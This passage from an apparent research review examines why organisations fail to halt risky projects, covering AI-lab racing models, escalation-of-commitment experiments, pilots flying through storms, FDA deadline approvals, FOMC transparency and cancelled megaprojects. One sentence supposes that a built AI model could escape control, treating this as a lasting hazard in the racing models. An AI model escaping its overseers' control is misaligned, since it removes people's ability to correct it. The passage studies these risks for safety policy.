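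Most AI companies have unreleased models, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when firms see each other's capabilities only after a delay. A firm can then race in secret and still be ahead when its rival finds out. With a discount rate of 3 and the other values as above, firms can keep to the safe pace at a hazard of 0.7 only if the delay is no longer than about 0.2 units of time. At a hazard of 0.9 the limit rises to about 0.6, and above 1 they can keep to the safe pace whatever the delay. Publishing capabilities, for example by placing an outside evaluator in each company, therefore makes restraint easier when the hazard is in the middle range. In *Racing to the Precipice* the same information often increases the danger, because teams cannot respond to what they learn about each other's conduct.

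Rivals can also share their findings. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) shows that if all labs published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace they would choose together, because no lab could get ahead. Gan acknowledges that in practice labs publish late and keep some work private.

In the *Racing to Ruin* model, news of a stop is always true, but competitors could verify little about Anthropic's training delay. If they give such an announcement little weight, it will have much the same effect as news that arrives late.

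### Temporary pauses and lasting dangers

The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* depends on stops being permanent. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume, threats to do so might drive the race past the ceiling, or might hold firms to an earlier stop that both prefer. Their follow-up supports the second possibility, showing that firms can keep to a safe pace if each expects the other to race after any breach. But one firm can't do this alone. In one of their numerical examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it gets from racing.

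The assumption that danger ends when development stops matters even more. An AI model that has already been built might still be stolen or escape control. Fudenberg and Koh derive the stopping rule for a hazard that persists at the level the technology has reached. Stopping then doesn't remove the existing danger, so only the increase counts. A firm compares its profit growth with λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the hazard rate, λ′ the speed at which it rises and r the discount rate. In the market-share example this ratio never exceeds κ, which is 0.4, while firms that are level gain 0.8 from advancing, so the ceiling of 3.5 disappears. A higher but steady background danger makes firms less cautious, because they have less of a future to protect.

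All these models also depend on a disaster ruining the rivals too. A failed drug or a lost rocket usually hurts one company and may help its competitors, so a company would not have this reason to stop when a rival does.

### More than two firms, and unequal ones

Fudenberg and Koh say that the argument for the ceiling extends to more than two firms. In the market-share example, when n firms are tied, each has a share of 1/n, so advancing raises a firm's profits at the rate β + γ(1 − 1/n). The ceiling rises from 3.5 with two firms to 3.9 with three and 4.5 with ten.

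Gan's calculations for three labs suggest that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. When the labs race, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, with a 4% chance. All four figures depend on a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which assumes the 18 months and the 75%. Gan calls the figures illustrative and finds that the model cannot reproduce the assumed racing speed if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. The model also has each lab commit to a constant level of research, so none can respond when it sees another stop.

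Unequal rivals may respond differently to the same news. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing one is not very capable, the trailing one doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a preregistered experiment, also suggests that the trailing firm takes more risks, as its title indicates. In Fudenberg and Koh's follow-up, the trailing firm races until it has caught up, so a leader that slows down for safety has to give up its lead first, a loss that two equal firms don't face.

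### When nobody knows the hazard

The firms in *Racing to Ruin* know exactly how dangerous each step is. If both firms in the market-share example believe that λ₀ is 0.1 when it is really 0.2, they will stop at 5.2 instead of 3.5, and the chance of disaster on the way rises from 78% to 97%. If only one firm makes this mistake and sees the other stop at 3.5, it will carry on alone to about 4.4, so seeing the stop doesn't help much if the two disagree about the danger.

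A stop could also change the rival's estimate. If a competent company halts a project, its rival may conclude that the company has found a serious hazard and look for the same fault in its own project. Or the rival may decide, like the outsiders in the reputation models, that the halted project was weak, and see a chance to get ahead.

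## Experiments on continuing and quitting in front of others

A stopping penalty can distort decisions only if observers think less of people who stop and decision-makers respond to that. Psychologists have tested both conditions in the laboratory. They have fairly good evidence that observers prefer people who carry on with a failing project. But they have found that the average difference between decisions made in public and those made in private is close to zero.

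### The escalation task

Most of these experiments use a version of a task that the organisational psychologist Barry Staw published in 1976. A participant plays a manager who picks a project, gets bad news about it and then decides whether to put in more money. In *Pride before the fall*, Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues (2017) gave 121 students in Amsterdam a version in which the manager spends €10 million of research money on either the consumer or the industrial products division. The chosen division then loses money for three years. The manager next divides another €20 million between the two divisions, and the researchers measure escalation by how much goes to the original choice.

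In other tasks, people can quit at any moment. Rubin, Brockner and colleagues (1980), in *Factors Affecting Entry into Psychological Traps*, had participants pay for each tick of a counter in the hope of winning a cash prize. This is closer to a long development programme, where costs mount until somebody decides to stop.

Staw originally found that people invested more in a failing choice when they had made it themselves. Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this result. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no sign of it among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists that failed replication and another with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating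 Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered (its plan was fixed in advance), found partial support for Staw's result.

An experimenter who adds an audience may be trying to strengthen an effect that barely exists. The Amsterdam students gave their original division an average of €10.5 million of the €20 million, close to an even split.

### What observers think of people who quit

In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) ran three preregistered online experiments with American adults. They recruited 3,888 people and analysed the answers of the 2,620 who passed comprehension checks.

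In the first experiment, 429 people read about a chief executive whose company had finished 90% of the work on a product when a competitor launched a better one. Some read that the chief executive spent the money to finish the product, and others that the chief executive cut the company's losses. Readers rated the chief executive who finished the product higher on integrity and benevolence, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation each. The gap in rated ability was 0.18 and may have been due to chance. Readers also rated the chief executive who finished the product as funnier, by 0.29, so some of the difference may come from a general liking for people who persist.

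The second experiment tested whether these opinions affected how people used money. Each of 602 people received a small bonus and could send any part of it to a partner. The researchers said they would triple whatever the participant sent, and that the partner would then decide how much to return. They described the partner as another online worker who had faced the same product decision, but the partner was fictitious. Participants sent 60% of the bonus when told the partner had finished the product and 47% when told the partner had quit. They therefore sent 29% more to finishers (calculated before rounding), a difference of 0.34 of a standard deviation.

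The stopping penalty here is monetary. After the tripling, a partner who quits receives 1.41 times the bonus instead of 1.80 times. If he keeps two thirds of what he receives, quitting costs him about a quarter of a bonus.

The observers had some reason for their preference. In the third experiment, 1,589 people took the partner's role, making the product decision themselves and then choosing what share of the tripled money to give back. Those who finished the product returned 35% and those who quit returned 31%, so a person who sent a dollar would have got back about $1.05 on average from someone who finished and $0.93 from someone who quit. The difference is small (0.19 of a standard deviation), and many people who quit were generous. But it supports one part of the economists' reputation models, in which rational outsiders can penalise a stop even if they have nothing against caution.

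Those models also assume that outsiders see stopping as a sign of low ability, but the evidence for this is mixed. Dorison and colleagues' readers drew conclusions mainly about character. They may have reasoned that someone who abandons a project could also abandon a partner. In four experiments and a replication, with 2,754 American adults in all, Umphres (2020) found that observers rated people who continued after an investment as more competent, as well as warmer and more confident. When real money was at stake, perceived competence helped to explain why observers rewarded people who continued.

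Umphres also found that when nobody had invested anything beforehand, the ratings reversed and observers preferred people who declined to go ahead. This makes it unlikely that observers simply admire boldness. It also suggests that the penalty for stopping grows with the amount already spent, so a company that stops early might lose little respect or even gain some.

### Deciding in public and in private

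In their third experiment, Dorison and colleagues tested whether people respond to the penalty for quitting, which is that observers send less to people who quit than to people who finish. Some participants learned that the other player would see whether they had finished the product and could consider this when deciding how much to send. The rest learned that the other player would never see their choice. The product was imaginary, so finishing it cost participants nothing.

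Participants nevertheless continued about equally often in both conditions. Ronay and colleagues made similar comparisons in two of their four studies, using a task in which a manager decides whether to fund the next stage of a product that has missed its target.

| Experiment | Participants | What made the decision public | Difference in public (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorison and colleagues, third experiment | 1,589 adults online | The other player would see the choice before sending money | Odds of continuing 1.05 times as high (0.84 to 1.32) |
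| Ronay and colleagues, third study | 108 students | Students expected to justify their choice to a small group | Willingness to continue 2.9 points lower out of 100 (8.4 lower to 2.7 higher) |
| Ronay and colleagues, fourth study | 380 adults online | Two teammates would read the decision and could approve a $1.50 bonus | Willingness to continue 0.4 points lower (5.3 lower to 4.4 higher) |

These results are compatible with a modest effect in either direction. If half of all participants continue in private, Dorison and colleagues' interval corresponds to between 46% and 57% continuing in public. The figure from Ronay and colleagues' fourth study concerns the second of three funding decisions and adjusts for the first, so it excludes any effect that publicity had on the first decision.

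Dorison and colleagues suggest that people have internalised how others would judge them. Someone who has learned over many years that quitters lose respect may be reluctant to quit even if nobody will find out. The researchers draw on Jillian Jordan and David Rand's argument that people follow a rule of thumb about reputation and display their virtues even without an audience.

If this is right, concern for reputation could cause much escalation without producing any distortion. Making the decision in private would not help, because the decision-makers would still have that concern. An experiment that compares public with private decisions could not detect this effect either. It would be better to compare people who have worked under different customs, such as engineers from a firm that thanks anyone who halts the production line and engineers from a firm that reprimands them.

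The result also has simpler explanations. Participants may not have known that quitting would cost them money, which Dorison and colleagues leave to future research. Some may have quit in public because they expected the other player to admire good sense. If about as many expected the opposite and continued, the two effects would cancel out. The audience was also a single stranger with a few cents to give, and the "private" decisions were not completely private, since participants knew that researchers would read their answers.

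An experimenter could separate some of these explanations by telling half the participants, truthfully, that observers send more money to people who continue. If those participants continued more often in public than in private, ignorance would explain much of the original result. If the information made no difference, an internalised concern would be a more likely explanation.

### Whom an audience moves, and which way

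An average effect of zero can also result from opposite effects on different people. Ronay and colleagues were testing whether overconfident people escalate more, not looking for such opposite effects. They measured confidence with a general-knowledge quiz in which participants said how sure they were of each answer. In each of the four studies, more than three quarters of the participants were surer than their scores justified.

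In the first study, 105 students expected to explain their investment decisions to a group. By the final round, an investment of €1,000 had an expected return of only €860, and the more confident students were more willing to continue with it. In the second study, students worked alone on the task with the two divisions, and the more confident ones put less money into their original choice. Publicity may explain the reversal, but the studies also used different tasks.

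The third and fourth studies therefore varied publicity within a single task. In the third, students who were ten points more confident were 4.7 points more willing to continue in public and 3.0 points less willing in private, although the private difference could be due to chance. By these estimates, publicity made students who were ten points more confident than average about 5 points more willing to continue, and those who were ten points less confident than average about 10 points less willing.

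The pattern was similar but weaker in the fourth study. A ten-point increase in confidence was associated with a 4.1-point increase in willingness in public and almost no difference in private, but the contrast between the two conditions did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Across all four studies, confidence correlated with escalation at 0.20 in public and −0.13 in private. The private correlation is compatible with zero, so it is safer to conclude that confidence mattered only in public than that its effect reversed in private.

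Even this conclusion is open to doubt. In the third study, a student who turned up alone went into the private condition, so assignment was not fully random. In the fourth study, participants filled in a questionnaire about heroic risk-taking before their last decision, and the more confident people in the public condition then became less willing to continue. Ronay and colleagues had expected the questionnaire to weaken the link between confidence and escalation, but it reversed it. They suggest, after the fact, that confident people may have resented the nudge.

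Continuing was not obviously a mistake in these two studies either. In the third, the manager had to spend another €3.18 million on a product with expected sales of €24.5 million a year. The bad news was a forecast market share of 26%, below the target of more than 30%. The product was a sensor for a car's airbags or brakes, but the bad news did not concern its safety.

If the pattern does hold, an audience that had no effect on the average participant could still push the average leader of an organisation towards continuing, because confident people are more likely to end up in charge. Ronay and colleagues cite earlier work in which overconfident people emerged as leaders of small groups.

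The direction of an audience's effect may also depend on what people think the audience wants. In *Face-saving and entrapment*, Brockner, Rubin and Lang (1981) told half their participants about the advantages of investing cautiously and the other half about the advantages of investing a lot. The second group invested more than twice as much. Socially anxious people followed the advice more closely than others, whichever advice they had heard. Anxious people in front of a large audience also followed it more closely than people with little anxiety in front of a small one. Because this last comparison varies both anxiety and audience size, it does not isolate the effect of the audience, but it fits the idea that anxious people try to do what they believe is expected of them. If so, an anxious launch controller who thought that important guests admired discipline would be more willing to call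 off a launch.

Timing may also matter. In a follow-up, the same researchers expected the costs of investing to influence people most at the start, and the wish to save face to influence them most later on. Someone can quit without embarrassment when she has spent very little, but has to explain the waste once she has spent most of her money. People have good reason to feel this way, since Umphres found that observers favoured those who declined a project until money had gone into it, after which the preference reversed.

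### Threats to self-image and status

Psychologists have stronger evidence about threats to a person's pride than about audiences. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) pooled research on escalation and concluded that a strong threat to the ego is one of its most powerful causes. They linked this threat to the wish to save face, prove oneself and keep one's reputation. They also said researchers had neglected social and structural causes, which is partly why Dorison and colleagues ran their experiments.

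Even without an audience, a manager may protect her ego by reading the evidence generously to convince herself that her original choice was sound. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, found that people responsible for a failed choice interpreted later information in favour of that choice. A team making a safety decision could underestimate the risk in the same way, whether or not anyone was watching.

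Renshon (2015), in *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, gave an escalation task to senior political and military leaders on an executive programme at Harvard, and to a comparison group of similar age and background. The task used real money and a story about war and peace. Fear of losing status, which is hard to separate from concern about other people's opinions, made participants more likely to keep putting money into a losing investment, but people with more power were less affected. This would suggest that a founder with secure control can stop a project more easily than a hired manager whose position is in doubt.

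Renshon's results also partly address the objection that these experiments rely on students, since the participants included people who make serious decisions for a living. The results are weaker evidence about publicity, because both an audience and a private defeat by a colleague can threaten someone's status.

### Answering for the reasons or for the result

Audiences hold decision-makers accountable for different things. A board that asks a manager how she reached her decision gives her a reason to examine the evidence carefully. If it will judge her only by how the project turns out, she has a reason to keep the project going in the hope that it recovers. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw reported experimental evidence that accountability for the decision process reduced escalation of commitment to a failing course of action, while accountability for the outcome tended to increase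 it.

The finding has not replicated well. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with materials and procedures as close as possible to the originals and did not get the same effects. They then ran a second experiment in which they held people accountable more forcefully. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records the replication as a failure. In *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023) tested for another reported benefit of accountability, a weaker tendency to avoid losses. Their first two experiments showed no effect of either kind of accountability.

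Simonson and Staw's experiment supported judging people by their methods, whereas in Prat's model it is sometimes better to judge them by results alone. Without a replication, the experiment gives little reason to prefer either policy.

Whether people watch a decision as it happens or read about it later may also matter. Karavanov (2006), in *Factors Affecting Entrapment Bias*, studied people who represented a constituency and might have to report back to it. *Factors Affecting Entrapment Bias* (2007), a paper on the same research, lists a duty to report and the absence of direct observation by the constituency among the conditions that may prevent entrapment. For a safety decision, this would favour letting a team decide in private and publish its reasons afterwards. However, one study is limited evidence for this approach, particularly when a better-known result about accountability has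 failed to replicate.

Accountability may have benefits that escalation tasks don't measure. Ronay and colleagues cite work by Philip Tetlock and others in which people who had to justify their judgements reasoned in more complex ways and became less overconfident. But in Ronay and colleagues' own studies, the people who started out most confident escalated more when they had to justify themselves. A review meeting might therefore improve the thinking of most of its members and still make an overconfident project leader harder to stop.

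### From imaginary products to real hazards

Small stakes alone need not distort these experiments, because dividing every gain, loss and penalty in a decision by a million leaves the highest acceptable chance of failure unchanged. The problem arises if the laboratory shrinks some of them more than others. In Dorison and colleagues' third experiment, the gain from success and the loss from failure were imaginary, and participants faced no penalty for failure. The penalty for stopping was the only real money that depended on the decision, so anyone who wanted the money and foresaw how observers would react should have continued every time in public. On this view, the experiment should have exaggerated the audience's influence, which makes the absence of an effect more surprising.

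Other features of the laboratory work in the opposite direction. Participants' reputations last for one anonymous exchange, whereas an engineer or a chief executive faces the same audience for years. Dorison and colleagues accept that their results might change with larger sums or repeated interactions. The tasks also take minutes, so nobody can build a career on a project. In Halac and Kremer's model, a manager conceals bad news only after his reputation has grown for some time, so an experiment that ends within an hour could miss this behaviour.

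The risks also differ greatly. In the last round of Ronay and colleagues' first study, the investment had an 80% chance of losing money, while safety decisions often concern a one in a hundred or one in a thousand chance of failure. Experiments with frequent failures cannot show how people weigh the penalty for stopping against the penalty for failing when failure is that rare.

These experiments also need many participants, because an audience can change only close decisions. If one participant in ten is undecided enough for an audience to matter, and publicity tips half of these towards continuing, the share who continue would rise by five percentage points, say from 50% to 55%. A researcher would need about 1,560 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Dorison and colleagues had about half that number, and the third study by Ronay and colleagues had about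 50 in each. In a real project, a five-point rise in the chance of launching when the team should stop could matter a great deal.

Perhaps the largest difference between this experiment and a safety decision is the reason for stopping. The chief executive in Dorison and colleagues' story faced a superior competitor, and finishing the product wasted money but endangered nobody. Readers thought it benevolent to finish. They might think the opposite if the company had found a fault that could kill its customers, since stopping would then be considerate and finishing selfish. They might also suspect that the fault was an excuse for abandoning a product that would have sold badly. A researcher could easily test this by replacing the competitor in the story with a defective brake sensor and seeing whom observers trust with their money.

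## Records of many decisions: pilots, drug reviewers, lenders and committees

Some professions keep records of thousands of similar risky decisions. The stakes are real, unlike those in most laboratory experiments. Because the records include decisions that ended well, as most do, researchers can calculate how often people carried on under different conditions, which they cannot do from a collection of disasters. But nobody assigned these conditions at random. Pilots who were running late may have met worse storms than those who were on time, and drugs approved at the last minute may have been doubtful from the start.

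### Flying into storms

*An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft* (Rhoda and Pawlak, 1999) compared the radar tracks of airliners arriving around Dallas and Fort Worth with weather data from nine thunderstorm days in 1997. It found nearly 2,000 encounters with storms in just over 60 hours of data. The pilots flew through about two thirds of the storms and around the rest.

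Air traffic controllers had a rule of thumb that pilots usually avoid rain of level 3 or above on a six-level scale. Rhoda and Pawlak found that the rule worked well far from the airport, but within 20 to 30 km of it, pilots flew through almost everything, including some level 4 and 5 storms. Accident researchers call this kind of behaviour **plan continuation**, which means continuing with the original plan after conditions have made it unsafe. But an aircraft close to the runway also has fewer ways around a storm.

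Pilots were also more likely to fly through heavy weather if another aircraft had used the same route in the previous ten minutes. The figures for storms farther out are Rhoda and Pawlak's totals minus their counts near the airport.

| Distance from the airport | Leading aircraft that flew through | Following aircraft that flew through |
|---|---|---|
| Within 25 km | 22 of 51 (43%) | 211 of 220 (96%) |
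| Farther out | 57 of 247 (23%) | 133 of 390 (34%) |
| All | 79 of 298 (27%) | 344 of 610 (56%) |

The overall gap of 30 percentage points overstates the effect of following, because followers met more of their storms near the airport, where most pilots carried on anyway. If both groups had met storms at the same mix of distances from the airport, the gap would be about 23 points.

Followers may have known more than leaders, because pilots report by radio how rough the air is, and earlier research had found that those behind take these reports into account. Rhoda and Pawlak had no recordings of the radio traffic, so they could not check what followers had heard. If the reports explain the gap, it isn't a distortion in the sense used here, since the followers had better information. A storm that one aircraft has crossed safely is also more likely than most to be safe for the next. However,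 in twelve hours of data from a cold front, Hyams (1999), in *Observations of aircraft proximity to weather for use in rerouting decision aids*, found that following aircraft spent slightly less time in bad weather than leading ones. That difference could be due to chance, and the weather may have been too severe for following another aircraft to make much difference.

Late flights were also more likely to go through storms. Rhoda and Pawlak counted a flight as late if it had taken at least 15 minutes longer than scheduled to reach the storm. They report that late flights went through heavy weather in 39 of 77 encounters (51%) and other flights in 79 of 531 (15%). These totals are inconsistent with those in the table. Some flights had no schedule data, and if both sets of totals covered the same encounters, those flights would have gone through 305 storms out of 300, which is impossible.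 The comparison for storms more than 25 km from the airport doesn't have this problem. In it, late flights went through 14 of 36 storms (39%) and other flights through 31 of 175 (18%).

A late pilot may be trying to make up time, but she may also be late because storms have held her up all afternoon. In that case she is flying on a worse day, with less fuel and fewer gaps between storms. Differences of this size can also arise without pressure. Pilots avoided 27% of storms without lightning by day and 11% at night, perhaps because they could see the clouds in daylight.

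None of these pilots had reporters or voters watching. Airlines' punctuality figures are public, but they don't show that a particular captain lost ten minutes by going round a storm. Rhoda and Pawlak also found no significant difference between airlines, although one might have expected a difference if some companies cared much more than others about their image. But only six airlines in their data had more than 20 heavy-weather encounters each, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

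### Landing after a bad approach

Airlines set criteria for a stable approach, such as limits on speed and rate of descent. A pilot whose approach doesn't meet them is supposed to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and pilots go around in about 3% of those. Out of 100,000 approaches, then, pilots break off about 120 unstable ones and continue with about 3,880.

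The foundation had commissioned *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) to find out why compliance was so poor. William Curtis blamed the policies. Flight Safety Foundation reported that the project's researchers thought the old criteria for an unstable approach, and the airlines' rules for responding to one, no longer suited the way pilots fly. If so, many of the 3,880 pilots were right that they could land safely, and the 3% reflects how little they respect the rule more than how often they take a bad risk.

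Curtis also calculated that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents, because 65% happen during approach and landing and a go-around would have prevented 83% of those. The calculation is based only on accidents and leaves out how many safe landings pilots would have to abandon to prevent one accident, and how many accidents would happen during the extra go-arounds.

Even so, the figures help test claims that an audience influenced a decision. About 97% of crews continue after an unstable approach, nearly all of them without an important guest on board. Suppose a crew with such a guest continues an unstable approach and crashes. If the approach was typical, the guest could have raised the chance of continuing by at most three percentage points. The guest could have mattered much more if the approach was so bad that most crews would have gone around. To tell which case applies, investigators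 would need go-around rates for approaches of similar severity.

A routine flight isn't entirely private either. Passengers notice when their aircraft climbs away from the runway, but few notice an unstable approach that ends in a normal landing. Controllers have to fit the aircraft back into the queue, and the captain may feel obliged to explain. This could be a small stopping penalty, though we can't tell from the published rates whether it affects anyone's decision.

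### Approving drugs before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug is safe enough to sell, and the drug's later history gives some idea of how good the decision was. In 1992 Congress let the agency collect fees from drug companies in return for faster reviews. The FDA had to review nine in ten drugs on time, which meant within six months for urgent ("priority") drugs and twelve months for most others. Congress cut the twelve-month limit to ten in 1997. If the FDA missed this target, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in funding for its staff.

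Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. By their estimates, a priority drug still under review in its sixth month was about 17 times as likely to win approval that month as it would have been before the deadline existed. In the fourth month it was only about twice as likely. Approval was also much more likely than before in the seventh month, so some reviewers apparently just missed the deadline. When Congress shortened the deadline for standard drugs, approvals bunched around the tenth month instead of the twelfth, which is good evidence that the deadline caused the bunching.

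Carpenter and colleagues then looked at what happened to drugs approved after 1992. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. They also led to more safety alerts. More of them had a dosage form taken off the market, but that difference could be due to chance.

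Carpenter and colleagues' explanation relies partly on visibility. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and Congress can punish it quickly, but a poor approval may take years to come to light, if it ever does. Yet the FDA also stood to lose money by missing deadlines, and a private contract with the same fees might have had the same effect. Their study therefore tested a public deadline combined with a financial penalty, not the effect of an audience alone.

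Drugs that raise difficult questions take longer to review, so the ones approved near the deadline might have been riskier anyway. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease each drug treats, its novelty and the company's experience. They also compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs that had reached the same point in their review before deadlines existed, and the difference in safety remained. This weakens the objection, though two drugs for the same disease can still differ in ways only the reviewers knew about.

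The sample also contains no rejected drugs. A reviewer can meet a deadline by turning a drug down, so the study can't show whether deadlines led the FDA to approve drugs it would otherwise have refused. Carpenter and colleagues suggest, based on records of the FDA's advisory committees, that staff short of time did less work on labels and on plans for managing risks. If so, the deadlines changed the conditions of release more than the decision to release. The deadlines also brought useful drugs to patients sooner, which may have outweighed the harm.

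Carpenter and two other colleagues published an earlier version of the finding in 2008, and the FDA disputed the data behind it. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records.

| | Severe safety problems, approved near a deadline | Severe safety problems, other drugs |
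|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 14% | 3% |
| Revised figures | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The corrections cut the ratio to three, from nearly five. The revised percentages correspond to severe problems with about 13 of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 11 of the other drugs. At the other drugs' rate, about four of the 88 would have had severe problems, so the difference comes from about nine drugs. With numbers this small, a dispute over a few warnings matters, although the association remained after this one.

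Reviewers also rush when nobody has set them a deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays, even where regulators have no explicit quotas, incentives or reporting requirements. Drugs approved in these surges have more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) reports that about 20% of approvals come in December, compared with about 8% if they were spread evenly over the year.

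Cohen and colleagues think that regulators are trying to meet their own production targets. Regulators may want to clear their desks before a holiday even when no outsider is watching, and that appears to be enough to lower the quality of a safety decision. This makes it hard to attribute the FDA's behaviour before official deadlines to public pressure. A researcher would have to show that reviewers rush more before a deadline that outsiders can see than before an equally strict one that is hidden from outsiders.

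### Committees whose words become public

Something close to such a comparison became possible in 1993 at the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates for the US Federal Reserve. Members knew that staff taped their meetings, but most believed the tapes were erased once the minutes were written. That autumn they learned that written transcripts had survived, and the committee soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. From one meeting to the next, members went from speaking privately to speaking for the record, while their job and most of their colleagues stayed the same.

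Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to analyse what members talked about before and after the change. They looked for two effects that economic theory predicts. Members might prepare better because outsiders could see their contributions (discipline), or they might avoid saying anything unusual (conformity).

A simple comparison of the years before and after 1993 would also reflect any change in the economy, so Hansen and colleagues compared members who had served for different lengths of time. Newer members have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more than it affects veterans. But a recession or a rise in inflation should change what everyone talks about.

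They found evidence of both effects. They compared the two by measuring how much influence members had on the discussion, and concluded that discipline was stronger. In an earlier version, Hansen and colleagues also judged that the debate became more informative overall. This is more encouraging than Prat's theoretical model, perhaps because committee members, unlike the expert in his model, could learn more before the meeting.

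A public transcript can make people in a safety meeting prepare better but speak up less, and the two effects can easily cancel out. Suppose there is a 60% chance that somebody has spotted a dangerous fault, and a 90% chance that this person mentions it. The fault then comes up in the meeting 54% of the time. If a transcript raises the chance of spotting the fault to 75% but lowers the chance of mentioning it to 70%, the fault comes up 52.5% of the time. If the chance of mentioning it falls only to 80%, the figure is 60%.

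In February 1994, a few months after the news about the transcripts, the Federal Reserve began announcing its interest-rate decisions immediately. If that change affected new members more than veterans, the comparison would wrongly include its effect in the effect of the transcripts. The study also measures what members said, and a better discussion doesn't always lead to a better decision.

Of all these records, this one comes closest to a natural experiment on visibility, but the committee was not deciding whether to halt something dangerous. Outsiders also had to wait five years to read what members had said. An engineer might be much more cautious about objecting if the objection would appear in the next morning's newspaper than if it would appear after the project had finished.

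### Loans that nobody wants to downgrade

Some banks try to prevent escalation of commitment by supervising troubled loans more closely or taking them away from the officers who approved them. In 2002, Gerry McNamara, Henry Moon and Philip Bromiley reported on a bank that did both. The measures reduced overcommitment to borrowers that the bank had already classed as risky. But they also made officers reluctant to admit that a borrower's position was getting worse, because a downgrade would lead to closer supervision.

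Suppose 100 borrowers get into trouble, and the bank loses 40 on each if it does nothing and 20 if it steps in. Stepping in every time saves it 2,000. If officers hide 40 of the cases to keep their supervisors away, it saves only 1,200. A researcher who looks only at the downgraded loans will still find that supervision halves the loss, because the hidden loans don't appear in the comparison.

The manager in Halac and Kremer's model also withholds bad news that only he can see. The loan officers' superiors could take a loan away from them, so their behaviour doesn't isolate the effect of being watched from the effect of losing control. Honest officers may also have disagreed with the ratings, or waited a few months to see whether a borrower would recover. Still, the finding suggests that when a company's safety rules require an outside review after a bad test result, the people who run the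 test may become slower to call a result bad. A record of stop decisions wouldn't show this delay, because it starts only when somebody raises a concern.

### Watched projects that were stopped

Governments and companies stop some large infrastructure projects even though these have nearly everything that is supposed to make stopping hard, including enormous costs, years of work and politicians who have promised results in public. *Digging in the megaproject's graveyard* (Juarez Cornelio, Sainati and Locatelli, 2023) covers 30 projects that ended during construction, 18 of them nuclear power projects. All but three cost at least $1 billion.

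They classed social and political opposition as the main reason in 17 cases and listed it among the three reasons they gave for each of the 30. Financial distress was the main reason in eight cases and a contributing one in 18 more. Governments almost always made the final decision, sometimes on direct instructions from the public. Austria gave up its Zwentendorf nuclear plant and Italy gave up its Montalto di Castro plant after national referendums. In these cases public attention helped stop the project.

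It did so mainly by giving outsiders power over the decision, rather than by changing the decision-maker's mind. The decision-maker was also often replaced. Barack Obama's administration rejected the Keystone XL oil pipeline, Donald Trump's allowed it and Joe Biden's withdrew the permit, after which the project ended in June 2021. A government that cancels its opponents' project doesn't have to admit its own mistake and may please its voters, so the stopping penalty can be negative for a newcomer even when it is large for the people who began the work.

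A project can also continue after going badly wrong in public view. Juarez Cornelio and colleagues describe the north–south metro line in Amsterdam, where leaks flooded the excavation and residents had to leave their homes. The city suspended the work while politicians debated whether to abandon it. Despite long delays and a large rise in cost, they continued because they decided the project had gone too far to stop.

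The sample of 30 cannot show which of these outcomes is more common, because every project in it was terminated. Suppose that 30 out of 300 prominent projects end early, and 60 out of 300 obscure ones do. Prominent projects would then end early half as often, but a researcher who studied only the 30 prominent projects that ended early would find public opposition in all of them and conclude that publicity stops projects. Juarez Cornelio and colleagues also relied on newspapers, official websites and other public documents, which seldom record quiet cancellations.

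Few of the 30 were clear safety decisions. For example, construction of two reactors at the Virgil C. Summer plant in South Carolina stopped in 2017 after delays, cost overruns and a bankruptcy. A better test of publicity would use projects on which engineers had reported a similar danger at a similar stage of construction, including projects that later opened safely. It would compare how often projects were stopped when the press was covering them and when it was not.

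## Accident investigations in spaceflight and aviation

Records of many decisions show how often people carried on, but rarely what they were thinking. Accident investigators can learn more about this by collecting memos and recordings, questioning witnesses under oath and working out who knew what at each hour. They can often establish whether anyone mentioned a deadline, a customer or an important guest, and who had the authority to stop.

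Accident investigators can't find out what the same people would have decided if the public hadn't been watching. Witnesses may not know what influenced them. After a fatal accident, they also have reasons to deny that they gave in to pressure, or to claim that they would have objected if someone had told them more. Investigators also know which warning turned out to matter, while the people involved had to pick it out from many others.

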